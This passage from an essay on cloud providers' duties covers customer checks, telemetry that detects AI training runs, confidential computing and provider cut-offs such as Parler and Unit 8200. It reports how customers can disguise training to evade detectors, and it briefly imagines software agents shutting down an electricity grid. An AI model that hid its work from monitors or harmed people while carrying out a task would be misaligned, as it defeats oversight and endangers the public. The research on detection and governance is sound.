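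The objection that customers could go abroad to avoid an identity check is a better argument about how to design the law than about whether to have one. Going abroad takes time, and the customer may have to settle for worse chips and may attract the attention of the police. Some would-be attackers would manage it anyway, but others would give up or make a mistake.

### What the banks' record suggests

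The rules against money laundering, the model for all these proposals, have a poor record by some measures. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances worldwide, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover from criminals. If banks achieve so little after decades of practice, there is reason to doubt that cloud companies would do better.

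Pol's figures depend on an estimate of how much money criminals make, which nobody can measure directly. Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the data were too weak to judge how well the rules work. Weak data undermine confident claims of success as much as of failure. Money recovered is an incomplete measure of the benefit. If a smuggler gives up because no bank will open an account for him, there is nothing to confiscate, and bank records help the police to solve crimes even when the money has gone.

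The difference in scale is more important for computing power. Suppose a check detects every dangerous customer but also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. A bank that applies it to two million customers would flag about 100,000 innocent people, too many to investigate properly. A provider that applies it only to its 2,000 largest customers would flag about 100, and a small team could telephone them all. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a scheme for computing power could work better than the banking rules as long as it covers few customers. Dirty money passes through millions of ordinary accounts, whereas training a very capable model still takes more computing power than all but a few customers buy.

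But this advantage depends on the threshold. It would largely disappear if a few dozen chips were enough to do catastrophic harm, because the provider would then have to check nearly every customer, as a bank does.

Regulators fine banks for failing to report a criminal but seldom for reporting an honest customer, so banks file huge numbers of reports and sometimes drop whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones. A law that punished AWS heavily for missing one virus designer, but never for turning away a legitimate biologist, would similarly encourage it to refuse biologists. The law could counter this by giving rejected customers the right to an explanation and an appeal.

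### Beyond the law, and before it

A law of this kind could settle how thoroughly a provider must check its customers. Reasonable people disagree about whether AWS should spend an hour or a week checking a new customer, and somebody has to decide. If a legislature has decided in good faith, a provider that makes the required checks has a strong defence when people say it should have done more.

The law can't so easily settle what a provider should do about a danger it already knows of. Suppose the law requires providers to check customers who run more than 10^26 calculations, and a scientist warns AWS about the virus designers, who are using a fortieth of that. AWS could ignore the warning without breaking the threshold rule, but it would be as blameworthy as if the rule didn't exist. The legislature set the threshold to spare providers from investigating thousands of harmless customers,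 and that purpose doesn't excuse a provider from acting on good evidence about a dangerous one.

Compliance is also a weaker defence for a company that helped to write the rules. Egan and Heim recommend that the government design its scheme with industry, which makes sense because providers understand the technology. But a provider that argued for a high threshold, knowing that dangerous customers would fall below it, could hardly defend itself to the victims by saying it had obeyed the law.

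Where there is no law, competition excuses a provider from some precautions, but not from those that take little time or money. AWS might lose a customer by investigating it for three weeks, but it would lose almost nothing by spending an hour on basic checks and making sure someone reads warnings from scientists. Providers already check new accounts for fraud because fraud costs them money, so they can hardly call it impractical to check whether their largest customers might endanger other people.

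A provider that can't afford to take a more expensive precaution alone should at least support a common standard. In September 2026, six leading AI companies accepted voluntary safety standards that Trump called "morally binding", according to Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). But a voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, so the customers who most need checking can go to a provider that hasn't made one.

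Supporting a law doesn't excuse a company from acting before it passes. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in 2023 why cloud companies should know their customers, and Microsoft can check its own customers without a law requiring it to.

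## How much a provider can know about what a customer runs

A provider can't act on a danger it has no way of detecting, and we usually blame people for failing to prevent a harm only if they knew about the danger or should have known. People who hold the customer alone responsible tend to assume that providers see very little. Others think a contract can't settle duties to outsiders, and they blame a provider for missing what it could reasonably have found out. A law requiring providers to check on customers is useful only if the checks work.

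### What a provider sees

Heim and colleagues sorted the kinds of information a provider can have about its customers by how easily the provider can get each kind and how easily a customer can falsify it.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Yes | Who is renting, or who they claim to be | Often |
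| Number and type of chips | Yes, for billing | The largest job the customer could run | Hardly at all |
| Hours of use | Yes, for billing | An upper limit on the computation | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Usually, for maintenance | Whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users | To some extent, at a cost |
| Code and data | Not normally | What the customer is making | Unclear |

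Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already study how busy the chips are and how machines exchange data, to improve their services. Training a very large model leaves a recognisable pattern: tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, pass data among themselves in regular ways and exchange little with the internet. Serving a model to users is more variable because requests come and go.

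Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider can probably tell what type of job a customer is running, and how much computation it uses, without reading anything confidential. Knowing this doesn't tell the provider what a customer's model is for.

The last row of the table partly reflects a choice. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service that scans the memory of customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor. It scans each machine when it starts and every 30 minutes afterwards, looking for known cryptocurrency-mining software, among other things. Customers get this scanning as part of a paid security package and can turn it off. A provider that can find mining software in a running machine can't claim that looking inside is technically impossible. But looking might not help, because this kind of scan only finds programs already on a list, and the same program might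 be used to design either viruses or vaccines.

### Telling training from other work

In 2024 the best result Heim and colleagues could cite for this kind of classification was 95 percent accuracy, from software that sorted AI jobs on a research cluster. They thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given what could happen to a customer wrongly reported to a regulator. They also noted that researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, which probably made the jobs more uniform than real customers' work.

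Three studies from 2026 got better results. In one of them, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip. They recorded readings that the chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their software identified whether a job was training with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other jobs as training. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs involving no training would flag about 300.

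Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They could separate training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using one slow meter for a whole data centre. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations. There are 288 of these in a day, so a data centre that trained nothing would still set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's readings reduces this problem considerably.

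Customers can disguise training, which makes detection less accurate. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught three of the four disguises they tried at least 99 percent of the time, but caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. They raised this to at least 98 percent by adding a rule aimed at that disguise, but the improvement is little evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one.

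Disguising a workload, however, takes extra time or computation. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against their meter required 93 to 267 percent more computation for the same result. That would add substantially to the costs of a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, whereas a small group with a modest job might accept it.

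A cloud provider is better placed to know what a customer runs than a government inspector who must watch the data centre from outside. Rahman and Tajdari point out that someone who rents chips controls the programs but not the hypervisor or the hardware, and so can't easily tamper with the provider's readings. But Heim and colleagues say detailed readings are hard to collect when a customer rents a whole physical machine with none of the provider's software on it.

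These figures show that a provider can usually tell whether a large customer is training a model, but they are less convincing as a basis for reporting people to the authorities. The researchers again ran or simulated the jobs themselves, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter detects only a repeating cycle of work, which some harmless jobs also have.

A provider can learn more by asking customers what they are running and checking the answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggested this in 2024, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a way to check by comparing the current a chip draws with recordings of the work its operator has declared. But if the sham drug-discovery company declares that it is training a model, and the readings confirm it, AWS still doesn't know what the model is for.

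### The arithmetic of a large training run

Estimating the size of a training run takes four numbers: the chips, the hours, each chip's top speed, and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. Their result implies a top speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the sum is:

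60,000 chips × 2,160 hours × 3,600 × 6.3 × 10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 10^26 operations

This just reaches the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The provider knows the chips and hours from its own bills, and the top speed from the manufacturer. Only the utilisation is uncertain, but it can determine whether the booking reaches the threshold. At 20 percent, the same booking would come to 5.9 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold, and at 50 percent it would come to 1.5 × 10^26.

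The provider can still calculate an upper limit by assuming that every chip ran at full speed the whole time, which gives 2.9 × 10^26 operations. A customer whose upper limit is below the threshold can't have crossed it on that provider's machines, whatever it ran. The provider can therefore rule out nearly all its customers without measuring anything, and look closely only at the few that remain. It would still need to find out whether each of those had trained a single large model or fifty small ones.

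The method works well for estimating a workload's size but gives little indication of its danger. The order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, is a thousandth of the general one. Sixty-four of the newer chips from the earlier thousand-chip example would reach it in 18 days, for a little under $300,000 at the AWS price quoted there.

Using a model that somebody else has trained takes far less computing power. Eight of the same chips running for two days would perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the general threshold. The provider could not tell from the bill whether the customer was a student finishing a project or someone planning a murder.

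The firm whose software agents shut down the electricity grid would be just as hard to spot. A good classifier would correctly classify the firm's machines as serving a model rather than training one, but that would not show that anything was wrong. AWS might have seen traffic from the firm's machines to an electricity company's network, but it would have had no reason to suspect a problem unless the firm had told it which networks the test was supposed to reach.

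### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides a customer's work from the company that owns the machine. Ordinarily, whoever controls the hypervisor can read a customer's programs and data while the machine is using them. In confidential mode, the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, so the provider can't read the customer's work but can still switch the machine off. Before the customer sends any data, the hardware can provide a signed record of the software the machine has loaded, a step called attestation. The technique began with ordinary processors, and Nvidia extended it to AI chips with the generation that includes the H100, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

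Confidential computing no longer slows most work by much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without it on a machine with eight recent chips. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when serving a model and 10 to 13 percent when training one. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in low figures, but *From Models to Services* (2026) also reports a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most requests to language models on older chips.

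Confidential computing makes it harder for providers to see what their customers are doing. Nvidia's tools for tracing a chip's activity turn off in this mode, and Google's scanner can't check confidential machines for mining software. But the provider still knows who the customer is, how many chips they rent and for how long. Asad and Grunseid found that the mode doesn't increase energy use, so a provider could probably still use a power meter to tell training from other work.

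AWS already promises not to look at customers' content except in limited circumstances, so the main change is that it can't look even when it has a good reason. If a scientist warned AWS about the virus designers, or a court ordered a search, nobody at AWS could look inside the machine to check.

### Choosing not to know

The provider decides whether to offer confidential machines, so its ignorance is partly its own doing. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, explains that where a crime requires knowledge, US federal courts also convict people who were wilfully blind, meaning that they arranged their own ignorance. In one of his examples, a man who is paid to carry a sealed box between two people he knows are drug dealers can't defend himself by saying that he never looked inside.

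A provider that rents sealed machines to the public is not much like this courier, who already knew something damning about the two people he was dealing with. Most customers who want a sealed machine have respectable reasons, such as protecting patients' records.

*Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) proposes a test that fits this difference, under which deliberate ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain ignorant is not itself justified. The test is meant to separate drug couriers from professionals such as defence lawyers. Luban (1999) writes in *Contrived Ignorance* that defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it, and cut off those who seem too eager to confess. The 2009 article argues that a lawyer can be justified in not knowing whether a client is telling the truth, while a courier who won't look in the box is not justified.

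Encrypting customers' work passes this test because it protects honest people from thieves, prying employees and competitors. But a provider has to justify each kind of ignorance separately, just as a bank that never looks inside its safe-deposit boxes still asks who is renting them. If anything, encryption gives the provider more reason to check the customer, since it has given up other ways of discovering a danger.

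A harder case is a provider that does the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose AWS's lawyers had recommended confidential machines so that the company could deny knowing anything. The 2009 article rejects a rival theory, from Husak and Callender, that makes motive decisive. This seems right here, because the patients' records are equally safe whatever the lawyers' motive. But the motive would still be useful evidence, because a company that wanted deniability may well have avoided other questions, including some it had no good reason to avoid.

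AWS's position is much closer to the courier's once the scientist has warned it about a particular customer. The courier was at fault for carrying the box, not for failing to open it. AWS can't look inside the machine either, but it can ask the customer to explain its work and stop renting to that customer if the answers are poor.

American export law already takes a similar approach. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told exporters in May 2025 that they "may not self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. Knowledge under these rules includes having reason to know, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. Another law firm's note, Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, says the policy puts companies that rent out computing power on notice that customers based in China may be training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass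 destruction. The bureau might therefore treat a provider as knowing about a violation even if nobody had told it. These rules wouldn't cover an American group with its own plans for a virus, but they show that a government can refuse to accept self-imposed ignorance as an excuse from this industry.

According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), confidential computing could let customers prove specific facts about their work to a provider or regulator without revealing the rest. A drug company might prove that it had not trained its model on a listed set of dangerous viruses. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. If they become practical, a provider will find it harder to argue that it must either read all of a customer's data or know nothing about the customer's work. Even then, proof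 of what data a customer used would not show why they used it, since an honest vaccine maker might need to train on the listed viruses.

### Evidence that would settle it

Testing could settle some of this disagreement. Providers could run a classifier on a month of real customers' jobs, hire outsiders to add a few disguised jobs, and publish how often the classifier was wrong. This would show whether the accuracy figures from 2026 hold outside the laboratory.

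A separate experiment could test whether usage data can reveal a customer's purpose. Researchers could train pairs of models of the same size and design on different harmless data, such as human proteins and plant proteins, and see whether the power and network readings differ. If they don't, better meters won't help providers identify virus designers, and any provider with a duty to know about them will have to rely on who its customers are and what they say.

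Identity checks need a separate test. Independent testers could set up sham companies, some crude and some elaborate, and try to rent a thousand chips from each large provider. If an hour of checking exposed most of the shams, a provider that skipped it would have little excuse for not knowing that a customer was fake. But people who hold the customer alone responsible would be right in most cases involving competent attackers if even a week of checking exposed hardly any.

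After an incident, investigators should also examine the provider's records, including abuse reports, billing data and staff notes about the customer. These would show what the provider knew.

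## What happened when providers cut customers off

Cloud providers have occasionally stopped serving a customer because of what it did with their machines. Each time, they treated the customer's use as their concern, whatever the shared-responsibility model implies. It is harder to say whether they judged well. None of the customers described here was an AI developer, and as of early December 2026 no provider appears to have publicly suspended an AI developer over a dangerous workload.

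### WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing a collection of about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic and knocked it offline, so WikiLeaks moved the site to AWS, which could withstand such attacks. According to a Harvard-hosted blog post, *Amazon's WikiLeaks takedown* (2010), the move worked for a couple of days before AWS shut the site down.

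AWS could learn what WikiLeaks was doing without inspecting anything, because the cables were front-page news. According to The Hindu, Senator Joseph Lieberman, who considered WikiLeaks a threat to national security, had also called the company. Lieberman claimed credit for the removal. Amazon denied giving in to the government and said WikiLeaks had broken two of its terms, which required customers to control the rights to their content and ensure that it would not injure anyone. In the statement reproduced in *Amazon: why we dumped WikiLeaks*, the company doubted that WikiLeaks could have edited so many documents carefully enough to protect the people named in them. It also said AWS did not screen customers in advance.

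The complaint about rights was weak, since American copyright law doesn't protect the federal government's own documents, and newspapers were printing the cables too. The complaint about injury to third parties was stronger. But AWS acted so soon after the senator's call that nobody outside the company can tell whether it was enforcing its rules or doing what a politician wanted. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying and soon moved to another server, its third in a short time, according to exchange4media's *International* (2010).

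### Parler

Parler was a social network, popular with American conservatives, that removed as few posts as it could. Around the 2020 presidential election, AWS received reports that Parler was leaving up posts that encouraged violence. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) records both companies' accounts of what followed. AWS said it had raised the posts with Parler repeatedly over several weeks. Parler said that AWS had seemed eager to expand their relationship and first alleged a serious breach only hours before cutting it off. Both accounts could be true if AWS's sales staff were seeking more business from Parler while other employees were complaining to it about the posts.

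On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler that it posed "a very real risk to public safety" and would lose its service at the end of the following day. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued AWS the next morning. It admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that had potentially encouraged violence.

Parler mainly argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a serious breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected this because the next clause let AWS terminate the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend any customer in breach. Parler hadn't denied being in breach. Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter, where users posted similar things, but it had no evidence of any agreement, and AWS did not host Twitter's main service. Rothstein left open whether the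 cut-off would destroy Parler, and noted Parler's admission that money could compensate for much of the harm. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest required AWS to host violent content.

The ruling was preliminary and concerned only whether AWS was entitled to cut Parler off, so it doesn't support the view that AWS was obliged to do so, or should have done so sooner. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that on the day of the ruling Parler had only a bare-bones website, which relied on a Russian-owned service.

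### Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic-intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

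How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, though Microsoft says the chief executive stayed for only ten minutes. Engineers from both sides then together built the unit a separate area within Azure. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives weren't supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing, but knew that it was audio and that the army's own servers were full. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians and had been helping the unit with cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed any data for it.

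Microsoft had already investigated once. According to The New Arab, the Associated Press had reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it had no "visibility" into software that customers ran on their own servers, or into Israeli government clouds supplied by other companies. But the files at issue in August were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands, so neither limit explains why the first review missed them.

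The law firm Covington & Burling conducted the second review. It worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements and emails, and, like the first review, didn't open the customer's files. It found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. He cited the company's standard terms, which prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. He also thanked the Guardian, because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises.

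The first review had also used interviews and documents, so Microsoft probably had some of this evidence in May but didn't know what to look for. It hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the evidence was. The company now seems to have known more than its May statement implied, though that doesn't prove its executives knew about the recordings.

The unit had already withdrawn its data by the time Microsoft acted, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after the Guardian's article and may have been on their way to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary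 Role* that unnamed military officials said the cut-off had done "no damage" to the army's capabilities, although they would have had reason to say so in any case. In June 2026, Microsoft released its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged and acknowledged reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

The cut-off may also have caused a problem that Microsoft didn't intend. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to stop prosecutors from authenticating six recordings.

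### The prosecutor's email and the Indian refinery

Two other cases from 2025 worry people who think cloud companies have too much power. In both, a government had imposed sanctions on a user of Microsoft's services, but nobody accused that user of using them to do harm.

President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and had to switch to a Swiss provider, as the Associated Press reported in May and JusticeInfo later recounted. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection" of the official, but had never suspended its services to the court. This left unclear who had disconnected him. Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision (House of Commons Business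 and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One MP answered that Khan had no reason to stop using his own account. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence, but still maintains that the court decides which of its users have access. Even if Microsoft's account is right, the court was responding to an American sanction and depended on an American supplier.

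Nayara Energy is an Indian refiner, partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, with about 8 percent of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025. According to S&P Global, Nayara complained ten days later that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data based on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, before the hearing. Rediff (2025) reported that the court recorded the immediate complaint as settled and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had read the sanctions correctly.

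Sanctions depend mainly on who the customer is, so these cases are poor evidence of how well Microsoft would judge whether a workload is dangerous. They do show how much harm a mistaken cut-off could do, since a refinery that loses its computers can affect people who aren't Microsoft customers. They also show that any government a provider must obey can use the provider's power to cut people off. A duty to stop catastrophic uses should therefore be narrow, and any appeal against a cut-off should be quick.

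Berger, a legal scholar, has a similar concern about the Unit 8200 case, even though he thinks technology companies must not help with illegal surveillance. Courts and governments tend to defer to the security services in wartime, so the provider is one of the few checks on them. But he asks how well placed companies are to judge, and wants them to publish clear policies in advance.

### Does the customer simply go elsewhere?

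WikiLeaks found another host, Parler found at least a partial one, and the Israeli military reportedly had another in mind for its recordings. Providers can cite these cases to argue that cutting customers off only sends them elsewhere and protects nobody.

Moving takes time, however. According to Ynetnews, transferring the unit's work to a new provider and retraining its staff could take months. Parler was still barely functioning ten days after AWS suspended it.

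AI work would often be easier to move. Over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second, 8,000 terabytes would take about a week:

8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits a second = 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes and would cross the same connection in under three minutes. A shortage of chips, however, might hold up an AI developer. A customer in the middle of a training run on 60,000 chips could not easily find as many idle elsewhere, whereas the group designing a virus might replace its small booking the same afternoon. The objection that customers will just move to another provider is therefore stronger against policing small jobs than large ones. Unfortunately, a small group with a modest job may be more likely to commit murder.

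When the harm would be catastrophic, a provider has a strong case for refusing a customer even if that customer may find another provider. To take invented figures, suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of releasing a virus that would kill a million people, and an 80 percent chance of finding an equally good provider if AWS refuses to serve it. Refusal then cuts the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 8 percent, which saves 20,000 lives on average. That is plainly worth the effort, though a refusal that fails four times out of five would hardly be worth it against a spammer.

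It also matters whether the provider tells anyone why it refused. If AWS closes the group's account and tells nobody, the next company sells it chips without the warning AWS had. The Guardian's article had at least alerted every other cloud company to Unit 8200's recordings. If a project is secret, only a report to the police or other providers could alert them.

Large customers can also try to prevent a cut-off. Israeli officials feared that Google or Amazon might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders and withdraw their services. The two companies accepted stringent controls in their cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the Guardian's reporting. A leading AI developer would have similar reasons to bargain for protection, and perhaps similar leverage.

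### Who raised the alarm

In all three cases about use, the provider seems to have learned of the problem from outside sources rather than by monitoring its machines. WikiLeaks was famous, and a senator was complaining about it. AWS learned about Parler's posts from reports and suspended Parler only after a widely watched riot. Microsoft acted on Unit 8200 after journalists published what the company had missed in its first review.

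This is weaker evidence against monitoring than it seems, because the press rarely reports the cases that monitoring catches, such as accounts that providers close for fraud or spam. But a customer's purpose, unlike fraud, usually leaves no traces that software can recognise.

The press is a poor safeguard against catastrophic use. The Unit 8200 investigation depended on insiders willing to talk and on leaked documents about a project that had run for years. A small group designing a virus might have no disaffected members and might finish within weeks. A reporter could still expose recklessness at a large AI developer, since many people would know about it.

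Microsoft's response to its failure relied mostly on people. Of the five improvements it announced in June 2026, one strengthens the review of national-security customers before they sign a contract, and another gives employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. The others cover security clearances, periodic reviews of its policies and guidance for staff. None involves monitoring what customers run. That is reasonable here, because the engineers who worked with the unit were better placed to guess its purpose than someone reading a power meter.

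### Does acting once create a duty to act again?

After AWS removed WikiLeaks, Lieberman said he would ask what it and other companies would do in future to keep stolen classified information off their services. Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025), a December 2025 letter, made a broader demand that Microsoft end every service Israel was using unlawfully and look for others that contributed to abuses. Both demands assume that a provider that has acted once must keep acting.

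If every refusal committed a provider to investigating all comparable customers, its lawyers would advise it never to refuse anyone, which is a good reason not to impose that obligation. Cloudflare had already found that one refusal leads to demands for others.

A provider that has cut off a customer still loses some of its excuses. It can no longer say that it never judges how customers use its service, and it knows more about the customer it cut off. If the virus designers came back to AWS under another name and the same person paid the bill, AWS could hardly claim not to know them.

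When a provider explains why it cut off a customer, it may commit itself to acting in other cases too. In explaining the decision about Unit 8200, Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had applied this principle "in every country around the world". If Microsoft has good evidence that another government's police force is using Azure for the same purpose, it needs either to act or to explain why that case is different. The reason AWS gave Parler, a risk to public safety, applies almost as widely, because other kinds of customers can pose that risk too.

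But the basic duty, if there is one, comes from knowing about a danger and being able to stop it, so it would also bind a provider that had never suspended a customer.

### When a cut-off comes too late

All three customers were accused of ongoing harm. WikiLeaks had more cables to release, Parler's users were still posting, and Unit 8200 was reportedly still adding recordings. Even a provider that acted late could hope to prevent some further harm.

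A customer may need the machines only once to cause a catastrophe. Once the virus designers have their design, they can store it on a laptop and no longer need AWS. If software agents shut down an electricity grid, suspending the firm's account would stop them from doing more damage but wouldn't restore power.

Microsoft announced a review nine days after the Guardian's article and disabled the subscriptions after 50 days. A customer who booked a thousand chips for 28 days, starting on the day of the article, would have finished more than three weeks before the subscriptions were disabled. One who ran an existing model on eight chips for two days from the same date would have finished before Microsoft announced its review. AWS cut Parler off much faster, but it had been complaining for weeks before it gave notice.

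It is fair to warn an ordinary business before cutting it off, so that it can correct a mistake or save its data. But advance warning also gives a customer time to move the material that prompted the cutoff. Unit 8200 used the weeks after the article to remove its recordings, and a customer with a dangerous model could copy it elsewhere in minutes.

A provider could instead pause the machines first and investigate afterwards. Pausing the thousand-chip booking for two days would waste about $500,000 of computing, which the provider could refund, and a developer who saves its work regularly could resume from the last copy. If the pause turned out to be a false alarm about a virus, that would be a modest cost. Pausing a refinery's systems, or a model that hospitals rely on, could endanger people, so the provider would need much better evidence first.

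A provider can't even pause a job unless it receives a warning while the machines are running. With a two-day job, often no warning will come in time, and the provider's only real chance to prevent the harm is before it accepts the order.

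## Whether the division gives the duty to those best able to prevent the loss

Providers pay for any checks they make before accepting an order, and customers pay to run their workloads safely. The best practical defence of the shared-responsibility model is that it keeps these costs down by giving each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out the underlying idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent it at the least expense, and let that party decide which precautions are worth the money.

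The model seems to fit this idea well. AWS can guard one data centre on behalf of thousands of customers, while each customer knows which of its employees should have a password. By the same reasoning, the customer should answer for what it does with the computing power it rents, because it knows far more about its workload than AWS does. But the argument works only if the party given the task can prevent the loss most cheaply and stands to lose enough to make the effort. Three large security failures show how often both conditions hold.

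### Capital One's firewall

On 29 July 2019 the American bank Capital One announced that a hacker had stolen personal information the bank kept on AWS. The theft affected 106 million people, according to the Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). About 98 million of them were Americans who had applied for Capital One credit cards.

The bank had misconfigured a firewall. This let the intruder trick the firewall into passing requests to AWS's metadata service, which gives each rented machine temporary credentials for reaching other resources, such as stored files (Krebs on Security, 2019). The service would answer any program running on the machine, including the firewall, so the intruder got the credentials.

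Under the model, the customer is responsible for the firewall's settings and what it has permission to reach. AWS took this position when Senator Ron Wyden asked about the theft, replying that "sometimes humans make mistakes" (O'Gara, 2019). Banking Dive reported that Stephen Schmidt, the AWS security chief, said only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control". This is close to Calabresi's reasoning, since the party with the information can usually prevent the mistake most cheaply.

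Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They wrote in a letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, that Amazon knew or should have known about the weakness and that its competitors had dealt with it several years earlier. They concluded that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

In November 2019, less than four months after the bank's announcement, AWS released a safer version of the metadata service. A program must now first ask for a secret token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* says that this stops such firewalls from reaching the service in the vast majority of cases. So the bank could have prevented the theft by correcting a setting, and AWS could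 have prevented it by changing a design. AWS's change also protects customers who haven't noticed their own mistakes.

AWS still called the old version "fully secure" and left it on by default. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), it planned to make the new version the default for new types of machine only from mid-2024, although InfoQ (2023) called attackers' use of the old one "a known issue for many years". AWS had a reason to go slowly, because switching off the old version before updating a customer's software may break that software. But a default matters most to customers who never look at their settings, and these are probably the same customers who misconfigure their firewalls.

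Capital One paid for the theft. In August 2020 its regulator fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud (OCC, 2020). American Banker reported that Capital One also agreed to pay $190 million to settle a lawsuit against it and AWS, though both companies denied liability. The settlement comes to less than $2 for each of the 98 million Americans affected, before lawyers' fees.

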